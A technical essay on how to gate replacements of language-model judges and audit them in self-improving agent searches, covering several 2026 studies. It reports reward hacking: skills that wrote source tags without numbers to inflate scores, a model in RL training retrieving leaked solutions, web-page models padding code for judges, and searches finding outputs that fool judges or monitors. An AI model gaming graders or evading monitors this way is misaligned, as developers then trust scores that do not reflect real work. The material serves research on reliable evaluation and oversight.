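Developers revise a judge because they find mistakes in it and because the model it judges keeps changing. In one of Iacob and colleagues' control runs, an unchanging judge reviewed scientific papers written by a language model. By the end, the judge accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, so its verdicts could no longer help the search find a better writer.

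Someone then has to choose between the current judge (the incumbent) and a proposed replacement (the challenger). HASE and VeriEvolve could require a new evaluator to fix recorded mistakes without breaking earlier cases, because their evaluators were ordinary code. A language-model judge rarely gets every case right, so the acceptance test, or gate, has to compare two imperfect scores. These scores usually come from an anchor set, a fixed set of labelled items that every version of the judge answers. The gate has to distinguish a real improvement from chance, and the surrounding system needs a rule for handling the verdicts the incumbent has already given.

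### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces a judge

The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) searches for better agents and better judges at the same time. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which says that species must keep adapting because their competitors do, and the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change helps. The RQGM relies on test results instead of proofs.

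The system keeps an archive of workspaces. Each workspace holds the code and prompts for a task agent (such as a coder), a judge, and a meta-agent, a language model that edits workspaces. The meta-agent may change almost everything, including its own instructions, but not the software that runs the search and records the scores. The search proceeds in epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one judge, which scores the task agents' outputs until the epoch ends.
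2. During the epoch, the system alternates between creating edited workspaces and testing existing ones. It also runs the judges in those workspaces on the anchor set and counts their right and wrong answers.
3. At a checkpoint, it compares the incumbent with every challenger that has at least five results on the anchor set. The judge with the highest lower bound on its accuracy wins, and a tie keeps the incumbent.
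4. If a challenger wins, the system freezes it for the next epoch and erases every score that depended on the old judge.

Each score carries a list of the judges that influenced it, which makes the last step possible. Replacing the judge erases the old judge's verdicts on a coder's patches but keeps the coder's test results. The patches also stay in storage, and the new judge scores them only if the search returns to that coder. Iacob and colleagues found that when they skipped the erasure, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90, because the old verdicts outweighed the new ones.

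Checkpoints fall at powers of two, such as 1,024 and 2,048 evaluations. Because the gaps double, repeated rescoring never requires more than twice the total number of evaluations.

The meta-agent receives results only from a training set. The search prioritizes agents and judges by their results on a separate validation set, and the researchers use a third set only after the search has finished.

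### A challenger with 17 out of 20

The lower bound in step 3 is the 5% quantile of a Beta distribution:

Beta(1 + right answers, 1 + wrong answers).

This distribution describes how plausible each accuracy is after the test, assuming all were equally plausible beforehand. Under that assumption, the judge's accuracy has a 95% chance of being above the 5% quantile.

Suppose the incumbent gets 80 of 100 anchor items right and a challenger gets 17 of 20. The challenger's raw accuracy is higher, at 0.85 against 0.80, but its distribution, Beta(18, 4), is much wider than the incumbent's Beta(81, 21). The incumbent stays because its 5% quantile is 0.725, compared with only 0.671 for the challenger. A challenger with 85 of 100 right would replace the incumbent, because its 5% quantile would be 0.78.

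The rule protects against small samples, but it doesn't require a clear margin. With 18 of 20 right, the challenger would win by 0.729 to 0.725, so one answer decides the outcome. When both judges have answered 100 items, a judge with 81 right answers beats one with 80.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Iacob and colleagues give a bound on how much a replacement can cost. Let Q(e) be the score that judge e would get on the whole anchor set, and let q(e) be the estimate that the gate uses. Suppose every estimate is within η of the true value. A challenger wins only if q(new) is at least q(old), so

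Q(new) ≥ q(new) − η ≥ q(old) − η ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

The error η counts twice because the new judge's estimate may be too high while the old judge's is too low. If Q(old) is 0.80 and η is 0.02, an accepted new judge scores at least 0.76. If the gate runs every judge on the whole anchor set and compares exact scores, η is zero and the anchor score can only rise.

The bound applies to one replacement. If the gate makes new estimates at every checkpoint, the losses can add up, and ten replacements with η = 0.02 could lower the score by as much as 0.40. Using a quantile also makes η larger. An incumbent that gets 80 of 100 anchor items right has a Q of 0.80 and a quantile of 0.725, so η is at least 0.075 and the guarantee allows a loss of 0.15.

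Q measures performance only on the anchor set, so the bound holds even if some labels are wrong or the items no longer resemble the judge's current work. Q also counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, so a challenger can win while accepting more wrong outputs than the current judge does.

### Results, and what they rest on

The main comparison is with HGM-H, a similar search in which the evaluation never changes.

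| Task | RQGM | HGM-H | What decided the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, 28 coding tasks | 82.1% solved | 75.0% solved | Hidden tests |
| Polyglot, 166 coding tasks | 71.7% solved | 69.9% solved | Tests |
| Paper writing, 100 papers | 40.5% accepted | 21.8% accepted | Four language-model reviewers |
| Proof writing, 20 problems | 4.33 out of 7 | 3.73 out of 7 | Three language-model graders |

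The coding results are based on execution, but the differences are small. On DeepSWE, the percentages correspond to 23 and 21 tasks out of 28, and on Polyglot to 119 and 116 out of 166. Iacob and colleagues ran one search of each kind per task, so they don't know how much the results would vary between searches.

The paper-writing difference is much larger, but no human read the generated papers. Of the four reviewers, one accepted 5% of the best RQGM writer's papers and another accepted 86%, although all four preferred its papers to HGM-H's. One of the four came from the RQGM search itself. Human labels entered only through the reviewers' anchor set, which consisted of human-written papers with known accept-or-reject decisions. The 40.5% result took five times as much computation as the HGM-H result. With about equal computation, the RQGM's writer reached 38.8%.

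For proofs, the anchor set contained grades from human experts, but language models graded the final proofs. One of these graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader, the prover's average falls from 4.33 to 4.03, still above HGM-H's 3.60 but slightly below the 4.08 of a hand-designed prover.

### Whether the promoted judges could judge

The DeepSWE anchor set is a good example of one built from execution evidence. For each task, it contains a patch that passed the hidden tests and one that failed. The researchers chose failed patches that were as close to correct as possible, and these passed 91% of the tests on average. Language models wrote both patches, so a judge couldn't tell them apart by guessing whether a human wrote them.

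The system replaced its code reviewer 11 times on this benchmark. Iacob and colleagues compared the reviewers' verdicts with the test results for patches from the search. All the promoted reviewers except the last accepted nearly every patch. One of them accepted 92.0% of the passing patches and 92.0% of the failing ones, so its Youden index is zero.

The last reviewer was better at telling passing patches from failing ones. On 337 patches that earlier reviewers had also judged, it accepted 47% of the passing patches and 19% of the failing ones, for a Youden index of 0.28. The earlier reviewers had accepted 89% and 85%, for an index of 0.04. But even this reviewer, the best one, rejected more than half of the passing patches.

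The 82.1% is hard to attribute to the reviewers' verdicts, because the search had already created the winning coder after the third of the 11 replacements, when the reviewers could barely tell good patches from bad. Iacob and colleagues suggest that the reviewer may have helped in another way. Most accepted code changes affected parts of the workspace that the coder and the reviewer shared, so an edit meant for one could improve the other.

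A control experiment on proofs also leaves it uncertain whether replacing the judge helps. Graders from the full system agreed with human grades on 67.3% of 548 items, compared with 65.7% when graders could evolve but the grader guiding the search never changed. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

A gate that only compares a new judge with the current one can promote a series of poor judges, each only slightly better than the last. The gate could also require a minimum Youden index on recent outputs, and use test results alone until a judge reaches that minimum.

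### Turning accepted outputs into probes

Language-model judges often favour text written by language models. A reviewer from the HGM-H search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To counter this, the RQGM collected the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later challengers for rejecting them. Challengers still had to do well on the human-written papers.

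The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and between 29% and 31% of the papers from the RQGM's writers. It was 80% accurate on 100 human-written papers, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced. Half of those 100 papers had originally been accepted. The figures imply that the new reviewer accepted 31 of that half, down from 38, and one of the other 50, down from four.

Similar acceptance rates don't prove that the new reviewer is fair, because nobody knows how many of the AI-written papers deserved acceptance. The method assumes that the displaced reviewer was wrong about all of them. The method can be improved for patches, because tests can show which accepted patches were faulty. Without this check, it could reward rejecting good work, since most of the patches that the early DeepSWE reviewers accepted had passed the tests.

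### A judge made of small detectors

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a judge from small detectors, each of which checks for one kind of fault. For database queries, one detector checks for a missing GROUP BY clause, and another uses a language model to check whether the query matches the request. A detector can report a fault, report none or abstain. The system combines detectors with simple rules, such as "fail the output if any of these three finds a fault", so a person can read the finished judge and see why it rejected an output.

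The system searches for combinations with the help of ten reference items, five good and five bad. A language model labels these by comparing each output with a known good answer. A candidate judge's score has three parts:

score = (agreement on the ten items) × (agreement with the other detectors on unlabelled outputs)^w − λ × (size of the judge)

w and λ are small constants. The second factor penalises judges that have memorised the ten items but behave erratically on others. The gate also rules out any judge that gives every output the same verdict or gives no usable verdict on the reference items. A locked audit set, which the search for judges never uses, measures how well the judge transfers.

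The researchers used these judges to train agents that write "skills", which are short instructions for a fixed language model. They also ran the same process using real test results or, for reports, the best available scoring guide. The improvement with the self-built judge was 106% as large on Python exercises, 110% on database queries and 88% on reports.

These percentages are a poor measure of the judges' quality. On database queries, the judge agreed with the official execution results on only half of the audit set, yet retention was 110%. When the researchers removed the safeguards tied to the reference items, the report judge collapsed and passed 94% to 100% of the training attempts, yet the skills improved about as much. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to practice, which they say helps even when the grading is useless, so they assess the safeguards by whether the judge remains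 valid. Someone who used the collapsed judge to decide which reports to publish would have had almost no protection against bad ones.

The report experiment also produced a clear case of gaming. The scoring guide counted tags that identify the source of a number, and some skills led the model to write the tag without the number. The score rose by 0.26, but a separate language-model judge preferred the original reports in 88% of the pairs where it had a preference. After the researchers added a detector for tags without numbers, the share of such tags fell from about 30% to 1%.

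The separate judge also needed a correction. It still preferred the old reports because it penalized the tags that the task required. After the researchers explained the format, it preferred the repaired reports in 77% of decided pairs. The unrepaired reports won 51.5% under the same instructions, so the repair did improve the content.

Zhang and colleagues state that the method works best when code can detect the faults. With an early prompt, most failed database queries didn't compile, and the judge reached 85% agreement with the official results. After a better prompt removed those errors, the remaining failures were queries that ran but returned wrong values, and agreement fell to 50%. The study covers three kinds of task and outputs from one model, with three runs of each experiment and audit sets of 40 to 48 items. Zhang and colleagues also stress that the search can't create reliable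 labels if the ten reference items are bad.

The search for judges never reads the "locked" audit set, but the process that develops the skills uses it to decide when to undo changes. The reported scores could therefore be somewhat optimistic.

### The best of twenty challengers

Testing many challengers creates a problem even if every test is honest. Suppose developers test 20 challengers on 100 items, and each has a true accuracy of 0.80. Chance alone gives each measured score a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors too high:

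0.80 + 1.87 × 0.04 ≈ 0.875.

The winner's score is 7.5 points higher than its true accuracy. If the incumbent has a true accuracy of 0.85 and got 85 of the 100 items right, a single challenger has an 8% chance of beating that score, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 81%. A gate that promotes the top scorer will therefore usually replace the incumbent with a judge that is five points worse. The problem is smaller if the challengers make the same mistakes, because their scores then rise and fall together.

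The RQGM's lower quantile does not correct for this. When all judges have answered the same number of items, ranking them by quantile gives the same order as ranking by raw score. A judge that wins by luck with 87 of 100 items right has a quantile of 0.803, which is above its true accuracy.

The 2η guarantee covers all 20 challengers only if η is large enough to hold for all of them and the incumbent at once. If Q is accuracy on the whole population from which the 100 items were drawn, Hoeffding's inequality gives η ≈ 0.18 at 95% confidence, so the permitted loss is 0.37. Reducing that loss to 0.05 would take about 5,400 items.

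It takes much less work to choose a winner on one set and then compare only that winner with the incumbent on new items. The winner's expected score on those items is 0.80 again, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) criticises a version of the same error that occurs over time, in which researchers credit a system with its highest pass rate across many noisy rounds. The retention percentages in *Who Grades the Grader?* also use peak scores, although the inflation affects both sides of the comparison and may partly cancel out.

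The harness study changes the prompts and software around an agent, not its judge, but its rule for accepting a change would also suit judges. A language model proposes each change, then ordinary code runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and accepts the change only if the average gain exceeds twice its standard error. The researchers use a final test set only once, after the search is over.

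Comparing two judges item by item gives more information than comparing their totals. Suppose a challenger gets 85 of 100 items right and the incumbent gets 80. If the challenger fixes five of the incumbent's mistakes and makes no new ones, the gain is 2.3 standard errors and passes this gate. If it fixes ten and makes five new ones, the gain is only 1.3 standard errors and fails. The RQGM's rule uses only the totals, so it treats these two challengers alike.

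### Looking at the results more than once

A tester who doesn't want to fix the number of items in advance might check the result after each batch and stop as soon as the challenger looks significantly better, but this makes a false alarm more likely. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, ten evenly spaced checks raise the probability of a false alarm to about 19%, because random variation can produce a significant result at any of them.

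Anytime-valid tests keep the overall error rate at 5% however often the tester looks. One such test is a series of bets. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and considers only items on which exactly one of the two judges is right. The tester multiplies the wealth by 1.4 each time the challenger is right and by 0.6 each time the incumbent is right.

If the judges are equally good, both outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the tester has no expected gain. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 to at most 1 in 20. The tester can check after every item and accept the challenger as soon as the wealth reaches 20. That happens after 9 wins in a row, or after 12 wins and 2 losses.

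*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a related method to decide whether an agent may change its own prompts and settings. The method runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It calculates a lower bound on the difference in reward that remains valid however often the results are checked, then subtracts a penalty for how much the change shifts the rewards. It accepts the change if the result is no worse than a small tolerance allows, and otherwise keeps the old version.

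A long series of proposed changes needs a further safeguard, because a 5% risk for each change would soon add up. The gate therefore spends a fixed error budget in shrinking portions. The k-th test receives a share proportional to

1/(k log²(k + 1)).

With a total budget of 5%, the first test gets about 3.1%, the second 0.6% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never total more than 5%, no matter how many tests there are, but later changes need much stronger evidence. The designers accept that the gate may refuse every change indefinitely.

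They also say that they have not proved the gate safe when the agent's own proposals and behaviour change the data. Calculating the penalty requires knowing how strongly a change affects the agent's future tasks, which may be difficult to estimate. They left the gate out of their experiments on 52 SWE-bench Verified tasks because it took too long to run, so the gains they report there are not evidence for the gate.

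Anytime-valid tests allow a developer to check the results repeatedly as new items arrive, but they don't allow unlimited reuse of old items. The betting argument requires each new item to be unpredictable from what came before. That condition fails if the developer has revised the challenger after seeing its results on the same anchor set, and the leakage bound for hidden suites then applies instead.

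### Why leniency does more harm than noise

The decision to accept a new judge also has to depend on which kind of mistake it makes. *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper by the same seven researchers as the detector study, examines this question in agents that accumulate skills and discard, or "retire", the ones that don't work. The system retires a skill if, after enough trials, the judge has passed 45% or less of its uses.

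Let p be the share of uses in which the skill really succeeds and f the judge's false acceptance rate. The share that the judge passes is then

f + J × p,

where J is the Youden index. Consider a bad skill that succeeds 20% of the time.

| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Youden index | Share passed | Skill retired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Noisy | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.335 | Yes |
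| Lenient | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | No |

The noisy and lenient judges have the same Youden index, but only the noisy one lets the system retire the skill. Random noise pulls every skill's apparent success rate towards 50%, so a bad skill still looks worse than a good one and stays on the same side of 50%. The system needs about three times as many trials, but it can still find the bad skill. Leniency raises the apparent rate, most of all for the worst skills. Once the false acceptance rate exceeds 45%, even a skill that never works will seem to pass more than 45% of the time, and more trials won't change that.

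The researchers tested this by corrupting the verdicts of a rule-based grader during training. On a difficult set of report-writing tasks, the system retired about seven skills per run when the verdicts were accurate, and about as many when they contained random noise. When the grader had a false acceptance rate of 45%, the system retired none. In a Python experiment, a false acceptance rate of 70% reduced retirements to 0.3 per run.

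The effect on the quality of the finished work was much less certain. On the main set of reports, a false acceptance rate of 45% lowered the pass rate by 6.5 points, equivalent to fewer than two of the 28 evaluation tasks. A more sensitive comparison found no detectable harm. Where failures were common, quality held up even though retirement had stopped. Zhang and colleagues call the retirement mechanism a "blind curator" because it can stop working without visibly changing the overall score.

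The researchers recommend measuring the judge's false acceptance rate beforehand by planting known faults in good reports. The language-model judge they used for training was extremely strict, with a false acceptance rate of about 1% and a false rejection rate of about 95%. Retirement still worked with this judge, but its Youden index was only 0.04, so it could hardly tell good skills from bad ones. The corruption in the main experiments was random, and they did not test an agent that learns to exploit a judge's particular blind spots.

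The same distinction matters when choosing between judges. Suppose an anchor set contains 50 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones. Judge A accepts 40 of the correct outputs and 10 of the wrong ones, while judge B accepts all 50 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones. Both judge 80 items correctly and have a Youden index of 0.60, so the RQGM's basic rule would treat them as equal, even though B accepts twice as many wrong outputs. A gate can account for this difference by setting a separate limit on false acceptances and using enough wrong probes to estimate them usefully.

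## Why a judge can pass old probes and fail on new outputs

An anchor set contains outputs collected in the past. If the judge doesn't change, its score on those outputs stays the same, apart from random variation, whatever the judged model writes later. If a coding agent starts writing patches that fool the judge, the judge's false acceptance rate on new patches rises while its anchor score stays the same.

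### What a fixed anchor set can detect

Anchors are good at revealing changes in the judge itself. Many companies use a language model to score their product's answers, and investigate when the average score falls. But the judge often runs on another company's servers, and the provider can update it without notice, so a fall may mean that the product got worse or that the judge got stricter. Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a way to tell the two apart:

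1. Before monitoring starts, the developer sets aside 200 items that people have scored, and records the average gap between the judge's scores and the human ones.
2. For every five new items, the current judge also rescores one anchor chosen at random.
3. An anytime-valid betting test raises an alarm if the average gap moves in either direction. A separate test raises an alarm if the judge's scores on new answers fall.
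4. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it, the method blames the judge. If only the product alarm sounds, or the anchor alarm comes too late, it blames the product.

The waiting period is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new answers, and this can set off the product alarm first.

Yitao Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items, using chatbot answers and text summaries. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot answers and 50 of the 60 streams of summaries. When it used only 50 anchors and rescored them a quarter as often, it detected the change in four of 60 streams.

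A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it could make a healthy product look worse. With a waiting period of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot answers and all 120 streams of summaries. In half of these streams, the product had also got worse. When both change, the method reports only the judge's change, so the developer has to check the product again afterwards.

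Yitao Li proves that the anchor scores depend only on the fixed items, their human labels and the current judge. Li presents this as a strength, because a change in the product can't cause a false alarm about the judge. But anchors therefore can't show whether an unchanged judge is still accurate on new answers. If the product starts writing answers that the judge overrates, the scores on new answers rise and neither alarm sounds. If the product improves but adopts a style that the judge underrates, the method wrongly attributes the lower scores to a decline in the product.

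Anchors are also less likely to reveal a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as code, because the method pools them across topics.

### How the judge's errors distort a comparison

Developers often use a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better than the old one. The judge's error rates may differ between the two versions' outputs, so using the same judge for both does not guarantee a fair comparison.

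As before, p is the share of a version's outputs that are correct, and t and f are the shares of correct and wrong outputs that the judge accepts. The judge accepts a share f + Jp of all outputs, where J = t − f is the Youden index. Subtracting the old version's share from the new version's gives

judged difference = (f_new + J_new × p_new) − (f_old + J_old × p_old).

Adding and subtracting J_old × p_new splits this into two parts:

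judged difference = δ + J_old × (p_new − p_old),

where δ = (t_new − t_old) × p_new + (f_new − f_old) × (1 − p_new).

If the judge has the same error rates on both versions, δ is zero. The judged difference is then smaller than the true one but has the right sign, provided J is positive. If the error rates differ, δ can hide an improvement or create one that doesn't exist.

Suppose the old agent fixes 40% of bugs, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct patches and 10% of its wrong ones, so J = 0.8. The new agent fixes 43%, a true gain of 0.03. But it writes in an unfamiliar style, and the judge now accepts only about 81% of its correct patches. This makes δ about −0.04, and the judged difference is

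−0.04 + 0.8 × 0.03 = −0.016.

The better agent appears to be 1.6 points worse. An anchor set made of the old agent's patches would give no warning.

A developer might try to correct the judge's figures with the error rates measured on the old agent. The usual correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimate from epidemiology, subtracts the false acceptance rate from the share accepted and divides by J. The judge accepts 40.4% of the new agent's patches, so the corrected estimate is (0.404 − 0.10)/0.8 = 0.38. The true figure is 0.43, so the estimate is 0.05 too low.

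In general this error is δ/J_old. The correction removes the shrinkage but enlarges the error from the change of version. The uncorrected judged difference was wrong by −0.046, so reusing the old calibration made the comparison slightly worse. The error is much larger with a weak judge. If J_old were 0.25, a δ of −0.04 would produce an error of −0.16.

### Three judges and 20 upgrades

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) measured these effects on real coding agents. The patches came from 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, all of which used mini-SWE-agent with different models or settings and attempted the same 250 issues. Before collecting the main verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of older and newer versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The judges saw the issue and the patch, but not the tests or the agent's name. The benchmark's tests provided the reference results.

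Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts partway through. The main analysis covers the other three, which all judged the same 8,743 patches. "Error" in the table means the average distance, in percentage points, between the judged and tested differences.

| Judge | Median false acceptance | Median false rejection | Pairs with detectable version-dependent error | Error, uncorrected | Error, old calibration reused |
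|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 12 of 20 | 3.3 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 9 of 20 | 2.9 | 21.8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 11 of 20 | 5.1 | 16.5 |

Across the three judges, 32 of the 60 comparisons had a detectable version-dependent error. In simulations of judges whose errors depended only on the issue and the test result, about 1% of comparisons did. The 60 comparisons share agents and issues, so they are not independent.

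The medians don't show how widely false acceptance varied between agents. Gemini accepted 7.5% of the failed patches from one agent and 95% of those from another. Some of this spread may be because agents fail on different issues, so Jiapeng Li also compared failed patches for the same issue. The judges still accepted a larger share of the failures from more capable agents. The average rank correlation between an agent's solve rate and this adjusted measure of false acceptance was 0.82. False acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the more capable half of the agents than for the rest, depending on the judge.

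The judges also accepted more of the capable agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller than for incorrect patches, so their Youden index fell as the agents improved. Iyengar found a similar pattern in HumanEval, where the original tests accepted more of the wrong programs written by stronger models.

The effect on release decisions was smaller than these figures might suggest. The judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well, and none confidently chose the worse version in any of the 20 pairs. Decisions based on their verdicts differed from decisions based on tests in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge declared an improvement that the tests could not establish, and in three it missed one that the tests had found. The tests gave a positive estimate for six of those eight, so some of the improvements may be real.

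One of the less convincing upgrades combined a newer version of mini-SWE-agent with a higher effort setting for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests showed a change of −0.4 points (95% interval −5.2 to +4.4). GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed a gain of 8.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's showed a gain of 9.6, and both intervals excluded zero.

Simulated judges without version-dependent errors disagreed with the tests in about 33% of comparisons, compared with the 18% observed for the real judges. The simulated judges understated real improvements so much that many were no longer significant. The real judges favoured newer versions by an average of 6.8 points, which probably offset some of this understatement because many of the newer versions were better. Two errors can therefore cancel and leave a judge with the right decision.

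Reusing the old version's calibration was far more harmful. It raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The judges' median Youden indices on these pairs were 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied errors by roughly three to five. It also multiplied sampling noise, which explains part of the increase. With simulated judges that had no version-dependent error, the correction multiplied the comparison error by about 1.7 on average, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. In a quarter of the resampled datasets, at least one estimated Youden index was zero or negative, so the correction failed. In Claude's incomplete results, the error rose less, from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

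### A judge with a different standard

The same study found one confident reversal, in a comparison of two customer-service agents on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. GPT-4o scored 9 points lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the retail tasks when graded by the final database state, but 17.8 points higher when graded by GPT-6 Sol.

Under the written policy, an agent should not message the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in all of its conversations, while GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations. The database check did not test for this rule, but the judge's prompt included the question of whether the agent had followed the policy. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its 350 rejections of successful Claude conversations and in none of its 236 rejections of successful GPT-4o conversations.

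The judge therefore applied a stricter definition of success than the database check, at least in these cases. Whether its verdicts were wrong depends on whether the company cares about the rule. The developer has to decide this before measuring the judge. Otherwise, a difference in the agents' habits will look like a difference in the judge's accuracy. The stated reasons cover fewer than a third of the rejections, so the rule may not explain the whole reversal.

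### Failed explanations and remaining doubts

Capable agents might fool judges by describing their work persuasively. To test this, Jiapeng Li showed the judges 2,100 patches in three ways: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about another issue. Adding the agent's own message changed the three judges' false acceptance by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points, and every 95% interval included zero. A large average effect is therefore unlikely for short closing messages, but the experiment didn't cover full records of an agent's work.

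Another possible explanation is that capable agents' failures are close to correct. In AgentRewardBench, a set of web tasks with expert labels, judges accepted failures more often when other agents had solved the same task, which seemed to fit this explanation. Jiapeng Li predicted the same pattern for coding, but false acceptance instead fell by 38 to 48 points as the share of other agents that had solved an issue rose from none to all. Li's study shows that false acceptance rises with capability, but doesn't explain why.

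The web results were also weaker. Only 10 of 90 comparisons showed a detectable version-dependent error, and eight of these involved the same agent. Reusing another agent's calibration raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points.

After finishing the original study, Jiapeng Li repeated the capability analysis on eight submissions made with OpenHands, another coding agent. The average correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. This suggests that the pattern isn't specific to mini-SWE-agent. However, both analyses used the same 250 issues, and the submissions differed in model, date and computing budget as well as capability. Both analyses are also observational, so neither shows that making an agent more capable causes the judge to make more mistakes.

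Some of the apparent judge errors are probably test errors. GPT-5.5, reviewing separately with access to the maintainers' fix, disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted and 86 of 175 passing patches that most judges had rejected. It disputed the accepted failures no more often when they came from capable agents, so faulty tests don't seem to explain the main pattern. But GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may share the judges' biases. Two people are due to review 489 patches, but neither had supplied labels when the paper appeared. The code and individual verdicts are private, so others can't check the calculations.

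### Searching for outputs that fool the judge

The submissions in this study were ordinary attempts, and no one had used these judges to select them. A search that keeps whatever the judge accepts adds a separate problem, even if the judged model never changes.

Suppose 1% of an agent's wrong patches fool the judge. If the agent makes 100 independent wrong attempts, the chance that at least one of them fools it is

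1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63.

With 500 attempts, the chance that the judge accepts at least one incorrect patch is over 99%. The judge's false acceptance rate on a random sample is still 1%, but the search submits exactly the patches that the judge wrongly accepts.

If the agent rarely fixes the bug, most of the patches it submits can be wrong. Running the hidden tests on those patches would show this directly.

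Only a large number of random probes can rule out this danger. The judge's false acceptance rate must be at most about 0.05% to keep the chance that any of 100 wrong attempts deceives it below 5%. By the formula for hidden suites, showing this with 95% confidence takes roughly 6,000 wrong probes with no errors. For 10,000 attempts, it takes about 600,000 probes.

These calculations assume independent attempts. If an agent makes the same mistake in every attempt, more attempts add little risk. But a search that builds on earlier successes can spread a mistake that the judge has rewarded, as in Gozel's commit-first study.

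The tester should therefore let the search make as many attempts as the real system will, then run hidden tests on the outputs it finds. The winning outputs show how often the search ends in a wrong answer. To measure the false acceptance rate, the tester also needs a sample of the candidates that the judge rejected.

### The claim that no fixed judge is enough

Training combines both problems, because the model changes and the judge's own scores determine how. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the Alibaba group that develops the Qwen models, concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow", where the "policy" is the model in training. The paper argues that every test or judge only approximates what the user wants, and that training teaches the model to exploit the difference. Even a judge that isn't fooled can stop being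 useful if it gives nearly every output the same score.

The main evidence comes from training a Qwen model on software repairs, with test results as the reward. The researchers had removed later commits, which could contain the solution, from the repositories' histories and had cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Even so, the model retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of attempts. These attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

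The team then added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt for suspicious actions, such as opening the original fix, and lowers the reward when it finds one. After each stage of training, a language-model agent searches recent attempts for new shortcuts. The team adds recurring shortcuts to the monitor's rules to keep them up to date as the model's behaviour changes.

| Average over three SWE-bench variants | Without monitor | With monitor |
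|---|---|---|
| Passed tests without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed tests but triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

Someone who looked only at the tests would have preferred the model trained without the monitor. During training, that model's pass rate could keep rising while the share of passes that had no detected shortcut fell sharply.

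These results show that a fixed set of tests can become a poor guide during training, and that monitoring the model's behaviour can help. They are weaker evidence for constantly updating the monitor, because they compare an updated monitor with no monitor. A monitor with the original rules might have worked nearly as well. The monitor also defines which passes count as clean, and training penalised the model for triggering it, so the 60.5% could include shortcuts that the monitor did not detect.

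The Qwen Team also trained models to build web pages. Judges that looked at source code and screenshots rewarded longer code, so the models learned to write more and more of it. A judge that operated the page in a browser avoided this problem and produced better test scores. This shows that some judges are harder to exploit than others, but not that every fixed judge eventually fails. For agents that write whole repositories, the paper proposes updating the evaluator as the agent improves, but leaves this to future work.

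The claim is too broad if taken literally. A program that checks whether circles overlap, with the right tolerance, works just as well for a strong model as for a weak one. HASE's fixed evaluator is an example. The paper cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single program can decide every question about what other programs do. The theorem doesn't rule out an exact check of a particular output or a narrow property. The claim is much more plausible for bug reports and web pages, where nobody has written down everything that a correct result requires.

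### Comparing the remedies

| Check | What it can show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchors | Whether the judge has changed | Blind to errors that only new outputs cause |
| Fresh probes from the current model | The judge's error rates on that model's ordinary outputs | Needs new reference results for each version |
| Hidden tests on the search's winners | How often the search ends in a wrong answer | Applies only to that search and number of attempts |
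| Paired audit | Which of two versions is better | Needs many tasks if the versions are close |
| Updated tasks and monitoring rules | New kinds of shortcut | Makes scores from different dates hard to compare |

Fresh probes are most informative when run alongside the old anchors. If the judge does worse on both, it has probably changed. If it does worse only on the fresh probes, the new outputs are harder for it to judge, and restoring an earlier version is unlikely to help.

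A paired audit avoids the need to know the judge's error rates. The tester picks tasks at random, obtains reference results for both versions on each one, and calculates the average difference. The judge can contribute by scoring both versions on all the other tasks as well:

estimate = tested difference on audited tasks + λ × (judged difference on all tasks − judged difference on audited tasks).

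λ is a weight that controls how much the judge counts. Because the tester chose the audited tasks at random, the two judged differences are equal on average. The judge's mistakes therefore don't bias the estimate for a fixed λ, even if it favours one version.

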